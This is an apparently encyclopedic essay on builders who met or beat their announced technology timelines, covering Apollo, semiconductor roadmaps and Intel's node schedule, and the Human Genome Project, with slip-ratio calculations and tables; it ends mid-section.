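# Technologies whose builders met or beat their own announced timelines

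## Announced dates, and what counts as meeting one

People who build a new technology usually say when they expect to have it ready. A space agency names a year for a landing, a chip maker names a year for a smaller transistor, and governments, investors and rivals plan around these dates. Most of the dates prove too early, but some hold, and occasionally a builder finishes ahead of schedule, as the Human Genome Project did in sequencing human DNA. The word "builder" here covers any person or organisation making the technology, but not outside forecasters.

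Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, and the cases after it were found by searching for successes. They can show that builders can meet an announced date, and how, but not how often they do.

### Why the dates run early

Insider optimism is the tendency of builders to name dates earlier than those on which their technology arrives. Some of the evidence for it comes from Delphi surveys, in which the organisers question a panel of experts in several rounds and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) studied the experts who rated their own knowledge highest in a 1993 German survey and a 1998 Austrian one. He found that self-rating was a reasonable way to identify experts, but that the top-rated experts tended to be optimistic. Those in business were more optimistic than those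 in universities or public administration, including about whether a technology would come into being. Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' own involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to get a technology working and then into use. His study ranks groups by optimism but does not estimate how many years to add to a particular builder's date.

Involvement probably doesn't explain everything, because two groups equally close to a technology can arrive at quite different dates. In April 1958 the US Air Force drew up a plan to land a man on the Moon by the end of 1965, for about $1.5 billion. In *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, the historian John Logsdon contrasts such military plans with those of NASA, the civilian space agency, whose planners arrived at more conservative and eventually more realistic dates. Logsdon suggests that the military planners wanted authority to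 run a crewed space programme, and that an early date at a low price helped their case. The contrast is one of degree, because NASA also considered what would sell. Logsdon's *Project Apollo* records that when a NASA committee met in 1959 to choose a long-range goal, George Low, who ran human space flight at headquarters, argued for a Moon landing with intermediate steps because that approach would be "easier to sell".

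### Four statements that all pass for a timeline

A forecast is when the speaker expects something to happen. A target is a date the builder agrees to work towards, whether or not they think it the most likely one. A binding commitment is a target that the builder or its patron has promised to others, usually with money at stake, so that missing it has consequences. A private guess is what a builder tells a colleague when nobody is planning around the answer, as when the aeroplane inventor Wilbur Wright told his brother that human flight was decades away.

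An announced date can be a target or a forecast, and headline writers and builders both confuse the two. NASA (1962), a letter of 29 October from the agency's administrator James Webb to President Kennedy, distinguishes them unusually well. Webb gave late 1967 as the target for the first landing, but put the chance of meeting target dates set so far ahead at no better than fifty-fifty. He called the odds of landing before the decade ended "excellent". He explained that NASA chose "a date which is difficult, but not impossible to attain" and scheduled the work against it to keep up the pressure, and that nobody should treat the date as a certain forecast until later in development. The letter's forecast was therefore a landing sometime before 1970, and late 1967 was only its target.

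In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to accept his own pledge as "a firm commitment" and said it would be better not to go to the Moon at all than to go halfway. Congress added $549 million to NASA's budget within months. But according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, Kennedy soon began looking quietly for ways out of the pledge. Ten days after the speech he raised a joint mission with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested, and he proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963.

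The distinction affects how much credit a kept date deserves. Someone who correctly forecasts an event they cannot influence has shown some understanding of it. A builder who meets a target may have shown only that it could adjust the work to fit the date. NASA gave Kennedy cost estimates for several Moon landing dates. A landing in late 1967 would require $3.7 billion for the agency in fiscal year 1963 and $6.2 billion in 1964. Mid-1967 would require another $427 million immediately. Late 1966 would require roughly $900 million extra in the first year and $800 million in the second, along with double and triple shifts, parallel development of alternative components, and a schedule with no room for a significant test failure. When more money can buy an earlier date, meeting that date depends partly on the budget. Builders can also meet a target by setting it comfortably late, which takes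 no foresight.

A met target is still useful evidence. Money could not guarantee that NASA would meet whatever date it chose, as the later history of the lunar lander shows, and an organisation that repeatedly meets hard targets evidently knows something about its own work. But that is evidence of competence, and it tells us little about dates the organisation has no programme to meet.

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a Delphi survey run in the middle of the Apollo years at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The survey used 82 respondents in six panels and four questionnaires about two months apart. The space panel's specialists agreed remarkably closely on events they placed within the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. The panel's near-term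 forecasts therefore largely repeated existing targets, and the agreement reflected how well everyone knew the plan. For later events, the panels had no funded programme to rely on. The picture that Gordon and Helmer assembled from their answers included a permanent lunar base and crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus by 1984, and people landing on Mars by 2000, none of which happened.

### Three tests and a ratio

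Three questions make builders' dates comparable from one technology to the next:

- Did the technology arrive by the announced date?
- Did the builder deliver the original specification, meaning what exactly it promised for that date: the size, quality, quantity or use?
- Did informed outsiders expect it to take longer?

A builder can easily pass the date test by delivering less than it promised or by naming a late date. The specification test rules out the first, and the outsider test rules out the second. If everybody with relevant knowledge expected the technology within five years, a builder who promises it in eight and takes seven fails the outsider test.

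The slip ratio puts a number on the date test. It is the time actually taken divided by the time announced, with both counted from the day of the announcement:

slip ratio = (arrival − announcement) ÷ (announced date − announcement)

The slip ratio is the time a project took divided by the time its builder announced. A ratio below 1 means the project was early, and a ratio above 1 means it was late. For example, a builder who promises something in four years and takes five has a slip ratio of 1.25. Dividing is useful because a six-month delay is a bigger miss in a one-year project than in a ten-year one.

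The ratio depends heavily on which announcement it is measured from. Builders revise their dates, and a revision issued a month before completion will usually score close to 1 however far off the earlier dates were. Where a builder named only a year, the figures below use the last day of that year, which favours the builder.

### Apollo, scored twice

On 25 May 1961, Kennedy proposed to Congress the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". The landing came on 20 July 1969, about five months before the publicly announced deadline. It took 8.15 of the 8.60 years between the speech and the end of 1969, a slip ratio of 0.95.

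The government's internal working date had been 1967. In April 1961, answering a request from Vice President Johnson, NASA offered 1967 as a possible target for the earliest attempt, given an accelerated effort. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket engineers, told Johnson that an all-out crash programme could do it in 1967 or 1968. Logsdon reports that the budget plans assumed 1967 and that the first draft of Kennedy's speech apparently named that year. NASA had learned from Project Mercury, its first crewed programme, how hard distant targets are to meet, so it suggested "within the decade" instead, and the White House agreed. *The NASA Position* gives much the same account, attributes the suggestion to Webb, and adds that the change allowed two more years to solve problems.

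The 1967 target is beyond doubt, since it appears in both NASA's April reply and Webb's 1962 letter. The story of the redrafted speech is less certain, because Logsdon's source for it is an interview with Robert Seamans, then NASA's third-ranking official. The memorandum that Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed on 8 May, more than two weeks before the speech, already recommended lunar exploration "before the end of this decade", in the text that Logsdon quotes. NASA's intervention may therefore have restored the looser date more than invented it. Either way, the public date allowed more time than the internal one.

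*The NASA Position* mentions evidence, from another interview with Seamans, that American leaders expected a Soviet space spectacular in 1967 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. If so, the internal target of 1967 reflected politics as well as engineering.

Measured against 1967, the score changes. The table sets the pledge beside the other dates that builders gave.

| When | Statement | Date named | Slip ratio |
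|---|---|---|---|
| December 1959 | NASA's long-range plan | after 1970 | under 0.9 |
| February 1961 | Forecast by George Low's working group | 1968–1971 | 0.78 to 1.07 |
| April 1961 | NASA's possible target, given to Johnson | 1967 | 1.23 |
| May 1961 | Kennedy's commitment | end of 1969 | 0.95 |
| October 1962 | NASA's target, in Webb's letter | late 1967 | 1.30 |
| September 1963 | NASA's internal review, at the current pace | 1971 | 0.70 |

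Only the targets were missed, by 23 and 30 per cent. The best prediction was the least famous entry, the forecast from Low's group. The group wrote it before Kennedy had decided anything, and the midpoint of its range falls at the turn of 1969 and 1970. It forecast when landings could happen if someone paid for them. The 1959 plan looks pessimistic mainly because its planners did not foresee the funding.

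The entry for 1963 needs explaining because delays that year nearly caused NASA to miss its pledge. The schedule of October 1962 had called for the first crewed Apollo flight in March 1965, six uncrewed development flights of the Saturn V rocket, and a first landing attempt in the second half of 1967 at the earliest. It slipped almost at once. George Mueller, who took over human space flight at NASA in 1963, ordered a review and calculated that at the current pace the landing might not come until 1971. His predecessor had wanted more money, but Mueller changed the testing instead. He adopted what NASA called the "all-up" approach, in which engineers tested all of a rocket's parts together in a single flight instead of adding them one flight at a time. He cut the uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, of which NASA flew two, and cancelled the crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I. These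 changes helped NASA land earlier than he had forecast.

In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad during preparations for the first crewed flight set the schedule back by more than a year. By the time of the landing, the programme had used nearly nineteen of the twenty-four months of slack between the end of 1967 and the end of 1969. Without that slack, Apollo would be a standard example of insiders being too optimistic. NASA also doubts that the faster schedules Webb priced for Kennedy were ever possible. The lunar module, which carried astronauts down to the surface, was not ready to land until the summer of 1969 because its designers faced basic technical problems that extra funding would not have solved.

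Apollo easily passes the specification test, partly because Kennedy's pledge specified so little. He promised one landing and a safe return, and said nothing about bases, repeat visits or how many test flights would come first, so Mueller could cut the testing without breaking the promise. Apollo would have failed if the pledge had also included the cost estimate from Low's group, which was $7 billion for the whole landing programme. By November 1962 the Bureau of the Budget expected Apollo to cost $16.4 billion through 1967 alone.

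Whether outsiders expected a later date is harder to establish. NASA now describes the landing as a goal that seemed impossible to many at the time, but a successful agency is likely to remember it that way. The contemporary critics Logsdon quotes mostly objected to things other than the timetable's feasibility. Philip Abelson, a geophysicist who edited the journal *Science*, told a Senate committee in 1963 that an informal poll of scientists with no stake in NASA had gone 110 to 3 against the crewed lunar programme. He objected to its limited scientific value and the talent it drew from other fields. The physicist Polykarp Kusch disliked the haste. These objections don't show that either man expected the landing to be late. The RAND panel doesn't settle the question either, because its space specialists were largely working from the official timetable.

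When Kennedy set a date for the landing in 1961, Low's group had already concluded that landing safely needed no invention or breakthrough, and years of military and civilian studies pointed the same way. The project was a very large piece of engineering, but its principles were already known. Logsdon thinks a government that wants to repeat the feat should commit to a hard goal on a fixed timetable only if it can first establish, with some confidence, that the goal is feasible.

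## Industry roadmaps: how the chip industry kept its schedule and then lost it

Unlike Apollo, which had a single deadline, computer chip companies have had to meet a new one every two or three years. From the mid-1970s until 2014, new generations of chips arrived at a fairly steady pace. Chip makers, toolmakers and chemical suppliers, many of them rivals, all had to be ready at about the same time, and no single agency ran the work. From 1992 they coordinated it with a roadmap, a published and periodically revised series of dated technical targets.

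### Moore's forecast and his revision

The rhythm started as one builder's forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian firm that made integrated circuits, or chips: pieces of silicon that hold many transistors (electronic switches) and other components. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points for chips of 1959 to 1964, saw the number of components doubling every year, and extended the line to 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) puts the number that then fitted on a chip, at least in a laboratory, at about 60. Starting from 64, ten yearly doublings give

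64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536

which matches the figure of 65,000 that Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, gave for 1975.

Moore's graph tracked the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest, as the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) explains. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Beyond a certain size, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore was sure of the trend in the short term and less sure after that, though he expected it to stay "nearly constant for at least 10 years". The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reproduces the passage.

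Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, checked the result. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the component count had roughly doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. His latest point was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Counting from a single transistor in 1959, sixteen doublings make about 65,000, and he split that growth into its causes:

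20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × about 100 (cleverer design) ≈ 65,000

The lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Cleverer design let engineers waste less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components, and this had contributed more than either of the other causes.

The forecast came true on time, with two qualifications. In 1965 Moore had forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on sale, which is a somewhat more generous measure. The industry also reached his number partly by a route he had not expected. The economist Kenneth Flamm points out in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020) that in 1965 Moore did not anticipate how fast the lines on chips would get finer. Moore thought 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of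 a square inch at the precision manufacturers already had.

By splitting the growth into its causes, Moore could also see that it would slow. The 1975 memory chip had so little wasted space that he thought better design could add at most another factor of four. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, and those two changes alone had multiplied the number of components per chip by 640 in sixteen years, doubling it about every 21 months. Moore therefore expected the rate to fall to about one doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s, which is the version of Moore's law that most people now quote.

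The forecast was slightly too cautious for memory. Flamm describes how, from the mid-1970s, makers released a new generation of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, about every three years. Each generation stored four times as much as the one before, so capacity doubled about every 18 months.

### How a shared roadmap works

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node. A new node traditionally cuts the smallest dimension that a factory can reliably print by 30 per cent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor then takes up half the area. Flamm sets out what this does to cost:

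cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × area per transistor

If the part in brackets stays constant, a new node every three years cuts the cost of a transistor by 21 per cent a year, and a new node every two years cuts it by almost 30 per cent. That part did stay roughly constant over long periods, because factories occasionally switched to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which they cut chips.

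No chip maker could develop a new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, alone. Factories use light to print the patterns on a chip, a process called lithography. A sharper printer is useless without a light-sensitive coating that can hold the finer pattern, stencils accurate enough to produce it and instruments that can find the smaller defects. Suppliers need to have all of these ready at about the same time, because a toolmaker who finishes two years early has no customers and one who finishes two years late delays everyone else.

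American chip makers took up formal planning in the late 1980s to improve their competitive position. Their research consortium, SEMATECH, grew out of a series of planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. W. J. Spencer and T. E. Seidel, who both worked there, recount what followed in *International Technology Roadmaps*. In April 1991 a government committee and the White House science office gathered nearly 100 specialists and asked whether American firms could have a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. The specialists drew up a plan for doing so. The industry generally agreed that it could speed up but questioned whether it would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over the planning, under a committee that Moore himself chaired, and produced the first full national roadmap in 1992. The process went roughly like this:

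1. The organisers draft a table of what chip makers will need and when. The 1992 table covered fifteen years and took the smallest feature from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, with a new node every three years.
2. Working groups, one for each technology, translate the table into requirements for their own machines and materials. In 1992 there were eleven groups, and each had a cost budget as well as a technical one. Lithography could use up 35 per cent of the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon.
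3. The groups check their plans against each other. About 200 people spent three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992, alternating between separate and joint sessions until they agreed.
4. The authors mark the gaps. Where nobody has a workable solution for a requirement, later editions colour the entry red, so that companies, universities and governments can see where research is most urgent.
5. Suppliers work towards the dates, and the authors revise the table as results come in.

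Gargini and Doering oversaw production of the 2001 edition as chairman and American vice-chairman. *A high-level view* (Gargini and Doering, 2002) reports that the insulating layer inside each transistor had to become so thin that its entries turned red from 2005, pending a new material or some other solution. Intel put a new insulating material into production in 2007.

The dates on a roadmap are targets. Spencer and Seidel report that the 1994 edition assumed complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another fifteen years. Many experts doubted this, but there was no agreement on a slower rate. Spencer and Seidel concede that a roadmap is out of date and incorrect as soon as it is finished. The American roadmap cost about $1 million a year to maintain. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which chip research to fund.

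From 1998 the roadmap was international, and it was renamed the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). More than 800 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States contributed to the 2001 edition. Full editions came out in odd years and updates in even ones.

### Dates the industry beat

Later editions kept bringing the dates forward. The table shows the year each edition gave for each feature size in nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre).

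| Feature size | 1992 edition | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2004 (for 120 nm) | 2004 | 2002 | already reached, 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 65 to 70 nm | – | 2010 | – | 2007 |

The industry reached 130 nm one year ahead of the 1999 edition's date and three years ahead of the 1994 edition's. Counting from the end of each year, the slip ratios are about 0.67 and 0.7, respectively. The industry also came within about a year of the 1991 plan for 0.12 micrometres by 2000, which it had thought technically possible but perhaps not worth the money. The 100 nm entry for 2003 was still a plan when Gargini and Doering reported it.

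These dates also at least partly pass the outsider test, because many experts had doubted that the industry could keep up even the three-year pace.

The dates moved because the interval between nodes had shortened. Flamm finds that a new node arrived roughly every three years until 1995 and every two years after that. The exact turning point is uncertain. The roadmap first dated it to 1995 and later to 1998, and Flamm favours the mid-1990s. He traces the change to the early 1990s, when SEMATECH sponsored the roadmap partly to help American producers by speeding up new manufacturing technology.

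The roadmaps were slow to adopt the faster pace. The 1999 edition put 130 and 100 nm three years apart. The 2001 edition recorded the acceleration but forecast a return to three-year steps, with 90 nm in 2004, 65 nm in 2007, 45 nm in 2010, 32 nm in 2013 and 22 nm in 2016. This is an unusual case of a large group of builders repeatedly predicting dates that were too late.

### Intel's schedule

Intel stayed on the two-year pace for longer than the ITRS projected. It marketed this schedule as "tick-tock", with a new manufacturing process one year and a new processor design the next.

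Intel's early plans survive in press releases and slides. The company promised its 65 nm process for 2005. In early 2006 it showed the press slides that scheduled 45 nm for 2007 and 32 nm for 2009. *Intel 32nm Technology* (Bohr, 2009) added 22 nm for 2011, and *Intel’s Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology* (Bohr and Mistry, 2011) scheduled 14 nm for 2013 and 10 nm for 2015. The last five rows of the table come from the roadmap that Intel (2021) published that July.

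| Process | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 2005 | 2005 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 2007 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 2009 |
| 22 nm | 2011 | production in late 2011, chips on sale in 2012 |
| 14 nm | 2013 | first chips on sale in 2014 |
| 10 nm | 2015 | volume sales from the second half of 2019 |
| Intel 7 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Intel 4 | ready in late 2022, chips in 2023 | first chips on sale in December 2023 |
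| Intel 3 | ready in late 2023 | first chips on sale in June 2024 |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Intel dropped it before selling any chips |
| Intel 18A | early 2025 | first chips in late 2025, general sale in January 2026 |

Intel had good reason to be confident about the dates it kept. When it said a process was on track, it usually already had a working test chip, a simple memory made with that process about two years before production was due. It announced a 65 nm memory in November 2003 and a 45 nm one in early 2006, and it showed working 32 nm chips in 2007. Bohr and Mistry date the first 22 nm memory to September 2009. After that, Intel mostly had to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, and equip the factories.

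The plans for 14 and 10 nm that Bohr and Mistry presented in May 2011 extended the existing two-year schedule. At the time, 22 nm had not yet gone into production, and their slides show no test chip for either later process. The slip ratio, counted from that presentation, is about 1.3 for 14 nm and about 1.8 for 10 nm.

Intel's 10 nm date slipped in stages. The company had already moved it to late 2016 when its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed it again in July 2015, to the second half of 2017. He explained that the last two transitions suggested a rhythm "closer to 2.5 years than two", PCR reported. By the time Flamm wrote, Intel expected its next 10 nm processors in late 2019 at the earliest, and the gap between nodes was approaching five years. Intel filled the time with additional 14 nm designs and acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report.

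Lithography caused much of the trouble. Machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength, were not ready in time for Intel's date, so Intel had to print the finest 10 nm patterns in several passes with the older light, and too many chips came out defective. Two decades earlier, in 1994, the roadmap's lithography group had predicted that the industry would eventually have to give up ordinary optical printing, but it had no preferred replacement, according to Spencer and Seidel.

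### Five nodes in four years

In July 2021 Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised to regain the lead by 2025 under a plan the company called "five nodes in four years". As of late 2026 Intel can fairly claim to have recovered, but it achieved less than the slogan suggests.

Intel 7 was a refinement of the 10 nm process under a new name, and it was due within months of the announcement. Intel 3 was an improved version of Intel 4. Intel never sold a chip made with 20A. *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* (Sell, 2024) announced in September 2024 that the company was moving its engineers to 18A early because 18A already had few enough defects. Outside manufacturers would make most of the processor family that Intel had intended for 20A. Sell, an Intel vice-president, presented this as a benefit of early success, and engineers had used 20A to try out the new transistor and the new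 way of delivering power that 18A relies on. But most people in 2021 would not have understood "node" to mean a process that only served as practice for the next one.

Intel originally planned its 18A process for early 2025. McKay's *Intel unveils Panther Lake, first Core Ultra on 18A Process* reports that by October 2025 the company was about to begin volume production in Arizona, with the first laptop chips due to ship before the end of the year and go on general sale in January. If "early 2025" means the end of March, the slip ratio is about 1.2. TechInsights' outside analysis, *Intel Panther Lake on Intel 18A*, nonetheless describes the chip as on schedule, which is true of Intel's looser promise, made in 2024, to launch it during 2025. By either measure, 18A was a large improvement on the earlier process, which had a slip ratio of 1.8.

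Intel's factories then had to get good at making 18A chips. In July 2026, *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026) reported that 18A output for the quarter was about 25 per cent above target and that the cost of the main laptop chip had fallen by roughly half since January. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the yield had reached 70 per cent by November.

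The commercial side of the 2021 plan is further behind. Gelsinger also wanted Intel to run a foundry, a business that manufactures chips for other companies. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers supplied $293 million of the foundry's $5.8 billion in revenue, and the rest came from Intel itself. The foundry was still losing money that autumn. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) puts the loss at $1.9 billion.

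Intel next plans to start trial production on a process called 14A in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. In October 2026 it released a nearly final version of the design kit engineers need to lay out 14A chips. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* that the company had still not named a new outside customer for high-volume production.

### What arrived on those dates

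A date on a roadmap is attached to a specification, and the industry did not always deliver the whole of it.

Clock speed is the clearest miss. A processor's clock sets how many steps it can take per second, and the 2001 international roadmap projected speeds above 10 gigahertz, or ten billion steps a second, by 2010. Desktop processors in 2010 mostly ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and no mainstream processor has reached 10 since. Heat prevented higher speeds. Engineers had been lowering the voltage as transistors shrank to keep faster chips from overheating, but a transistor switches more slowly at a lower voltage. Engineers can compensate by making it switch on more easily, but then it leaks more current when it is off. Makers settled for clocks of a few gigahertz and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Flamm finds that the yearly improvement in processor performance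 fell sharply after the late 1990s, a period when new nodes were arriving faster than ever.

The industry relaxed or abandoned other targets more quietly. The 1999 roadmap called for much better insulation between the wires on a chip by 2005, and the 2001 roadmap relaxed that requirement, partly because designers had found ways to manage without it. Intel expected to switch to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22 nm node, which would have cut costs again. It made its 22 nm chips on the existing 300-millimetre wafers instead, and the industry never adopted the larger size.

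Node names also gradually stopped matching anything an engineer could measure. Intel dates the break to 1997, when the number in the name stopped matching the length of the transistor's gate, the part that turns it on and off. At first the gates were smaller than the names implied. The 2001 roadmap, for example, paired a 22 nm node in 2016 with a 9 nm gate. Later the names were mostly branding. In February 2009 Bohr listed a process with the internal code P1272 as "16nm", due in 2013. In May 2011 the same code and year appeared under the name "14 nm".

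Intel's 22 nm process came five years before the 2016 date in the 2001 roadmap, but the roadmap's figure referred to the spacing of lines on memory chips, while Intel's was the name of a process for making processors, so the two dates can't be compared directly.

Area per transistor is a better measure because it directly affects cost. Each new node should halve it. Using figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, Flamm calculates that the average area on Intel's chips fell by only 38 per cent per node between 130 and 22 nm, mainly because the wiring was becoming more complicated. Over the five steps from 130 nm (to 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm), halving would have left about 3 per cent of the original area, whereas cuts of 38 per cent leave about 9 per cent. Intel kept to its schedule in those years, but its area per transistor ended up nearly three times what halving would have produced.

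### Was Moore's law self-fulfilling?

People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that chips improved on schedule because the industry expected them to and invested accordingly. The abstract of a 2006 reprint of Moore's article also uses the phrase. If this is right, the kept dates are evidence more of the builders' ability to organise around a shared target than of their foresight.

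A supplier's investment pays off only if the other suppliers are ready at the same time, so each needs to guess what the others will do. A date that everybody believes in solves that problem, even if nobody has a strong reason to prefer it to a date a year earlier or later. Flamm thinks that Moore's prediction served this purpose informally before the roadmaps did formally. The timing also fits, since American firms set up the roadmap to go faster, and within a few years the interval between nodes had dropped from three years to two. Flamm concludes that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for more than a decade.

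But the trend is older than the roadmaps. Component counts had been doubling for years when Moore made his first forecast, so the forecast cannot have caused the growth it was based on. The three-year cycle of the 1970s and 1980s also began before the first national roadmap. An informal belief in Moore's law could have helped keep the industry on that cycle in the later part of the period, though it is hard to see how one would test this.

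The industry also moved faster than its forecasts. Moore predicted in 1975 that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, but memory makers achieved one every 18 months. The 1999 roadmap scheduled 130 nm for 2002, and it arrived earlier. Competition explains this better than a self-fulfilling prophecy does. Each firm can see from a published date when its rivals plan to be ready, and a firm that gets there first can make transistors at around half the cost for as long as its lead lasts.

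Intel's history supports this explanation. It had left the memory business in 1985 and let its manufacturing fall behind. By Flamm's calculation, it was three years behind the leading memory makers in 1991, one year behind in 1995 and level with them in 1997. It caught up by adopting a new node every two years while the others were still taking three. On this account, the two-year cycle resulted at least partly from Intel's effort to catch up, not from the roadmap alone.

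The two explanations are compatible, and there is no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare. Most plausibly, competition and falling costs produced the trend, while coordination helped shorten the interval from three years to two, since even a company in a hurry has to wait for its suppliers. Flamm reports that Intel and others apparently left the ITRS around 2012, shortly before the two-year cycle broke down. That could mean the cycle depended on coordination, or that companies saw less point in a shared schedule once the next steps became so difficult.

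Believing in a schedule was not enough by itself to keep it. Intel was strongly committed to its two-year cycle, which it had advertised to customers and investors for years, but its 10 nm process still came about four years late.

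## Falling unit costs: how the Human Genome Project finished early

The Human Genome Project's main task was to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. A laboratory in Texas could read its share without waiting for one in England, so the finish date depended mostly on how fast and how cheaply the laboratories could read. The project had fewer obstacles like the one that made Intel's 10 nm process about four years late, a hard manufacturing problem that the company had to solve before it could sell the chips in volume.

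### The promise and the result

The US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy started the Human Genome Project on 1 October 1990. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) and the Department of Energy led the American part, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, led the British part. NHGRI announced the project's completion on 14 April 2003. According to its *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), Congress was told at the outset that the work would finish by the end of 2005 and cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

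Counting from October 1990, the Human Genome Project took 12.5 of its planned 15.25 years, a slip ratio (time taken divided by time planned) of 0.82. In September 1998 its leaders moved the end date to the end of 2003. The project finished 4.6 years into the 5.3 that remained, a ratio of 0.87. This second result is arguably better, because the new deadline was two years earlier than the original.

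The project saved money by finishing early. Spread over 12.5 years, the American total of $2.7 billion is about $215 million a year, slightly more than the roughly $200 million that planners requested in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). That total excludes spending by foreign partners, and Goodman, in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998), reported an estimate that they would do about a third of the sequencing. Only a small part of the money went to sequencing human DNA. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page, the total also paid for work on other organisms, new technology, computing, studies of disease and research on ethics.

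Other large American projects of the time did worse. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who had led the project at NHGRI, the Wellcome Trust and the Department of Energy, list several with their target dates in *The Human Genome Project* (2003). One was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator due in 1999, which Congress cancelled in 1993. Another was Space Station Freedom, also due in 1999, which became the International Space Station and was still under construction a decade later.

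### How the centres read DNA

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a stretch, so the sequencing centres had to take the genome apart and work out how the pieces fitted together:

1. Technicians cut the DNA into large pieces, grew copies of each piece in bacteria and worked out where on the chromosomes it belonged. Biologists call such a copied piece a clone.
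2. They broke each clone at random into short, overlapping fragments for the machines to read. The chemistry produces copies of a fragment that stop at every possible position, each with a coloured dye marking its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a gel, the shortest travelling fastest, and a detector records the colours in order.
3. Software matched the overlaps and joined the fragments into longer stretches.
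4. People closed the remaining gaps and settled disagreements between readings, a step known as finishing.

Mardis, McPherson and colleagues (2002), in *What is Finished, and Why Does it Matter*, estimate that the automatic steps recover between 80 and nearly 100 per cent of the sequence, though typically in small pieces whose order is unknown. A genome in that state is called a draft. Finishing a draft is slow, and it accounted for at least half the cost according to *Rivals* (2002), a chapter of the memoir by John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, the main British laboratory.

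Repeats cause much of the difficulty. About half of the human genome consists of sequences that closely resemble others elsewhere, so two fragments can seem to overlap even when they come from different chromosomes. Labeling each fragment with the clone it came from gives the software far fewer chances to make that mistake.

### Work that twenty laboratories could share

Mapping the clones also let the centres divide the work. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, researchers brought written claims to the regions they meant to sequence and settled the overlaps. Twenty centres in six countries eventually took part. Managers tracked each centre's progress and were ready to reassign a slow centre's region, but Collins and colleagues report that this was never necessary.

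With work of this kind, two short formulas give the finish date:

years left = bases left ÷ bases finished per year

bases finished per year = yearly spending ÷ cost per base

On a fixed budget, halving the cost of sequencing a base doubles the sequencing speed. The table applies the formulas to a genome of 3 billion bases. It compares the world's sequencing capacity in October 1998 with the goal planners set that autumn and the rate the project had reached by November 2002.

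| | Bases finished per year | Cost per base | Implied spending per year | Time for one genome | Cost of one genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 capacity | 90 million | $0.50 | $45 million | 33 years | $1.5 billion |
| Goal for 2003 | 500 million | $0.25 | $125 million | 6 years | $750 million |
| Reached by 2002 | 1,400 million | $0.09 | $126 million | 2.1 years | $270 million |

At the 1998 rate, the centres would have finished around 2030. They sped up almost sixteenfold, roughly accounted for by a 2.8-fold rise in implied spending and a fall in the cost per base to less than a fifth. Implied spending in 2002 was almost exactly what the planners' goal would have required, so for the same money the centres produced nearly three times as much sequence as the planners had hoped.

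The centres needed at least some of that surplus. The 1998 planners wanted a third of the genome finished by the end of 2001 and the rest by the end of 2003. That left about 2 billion bases for the last two years, or a billion a year, which is twice their capacity goal of 500 million. Even if American laboratories did only two-thirds of the work, they would have had to finish about 670 million bases a year. The centres would already have done much of the reading for the draft, but 500 million a year would still have been tight.

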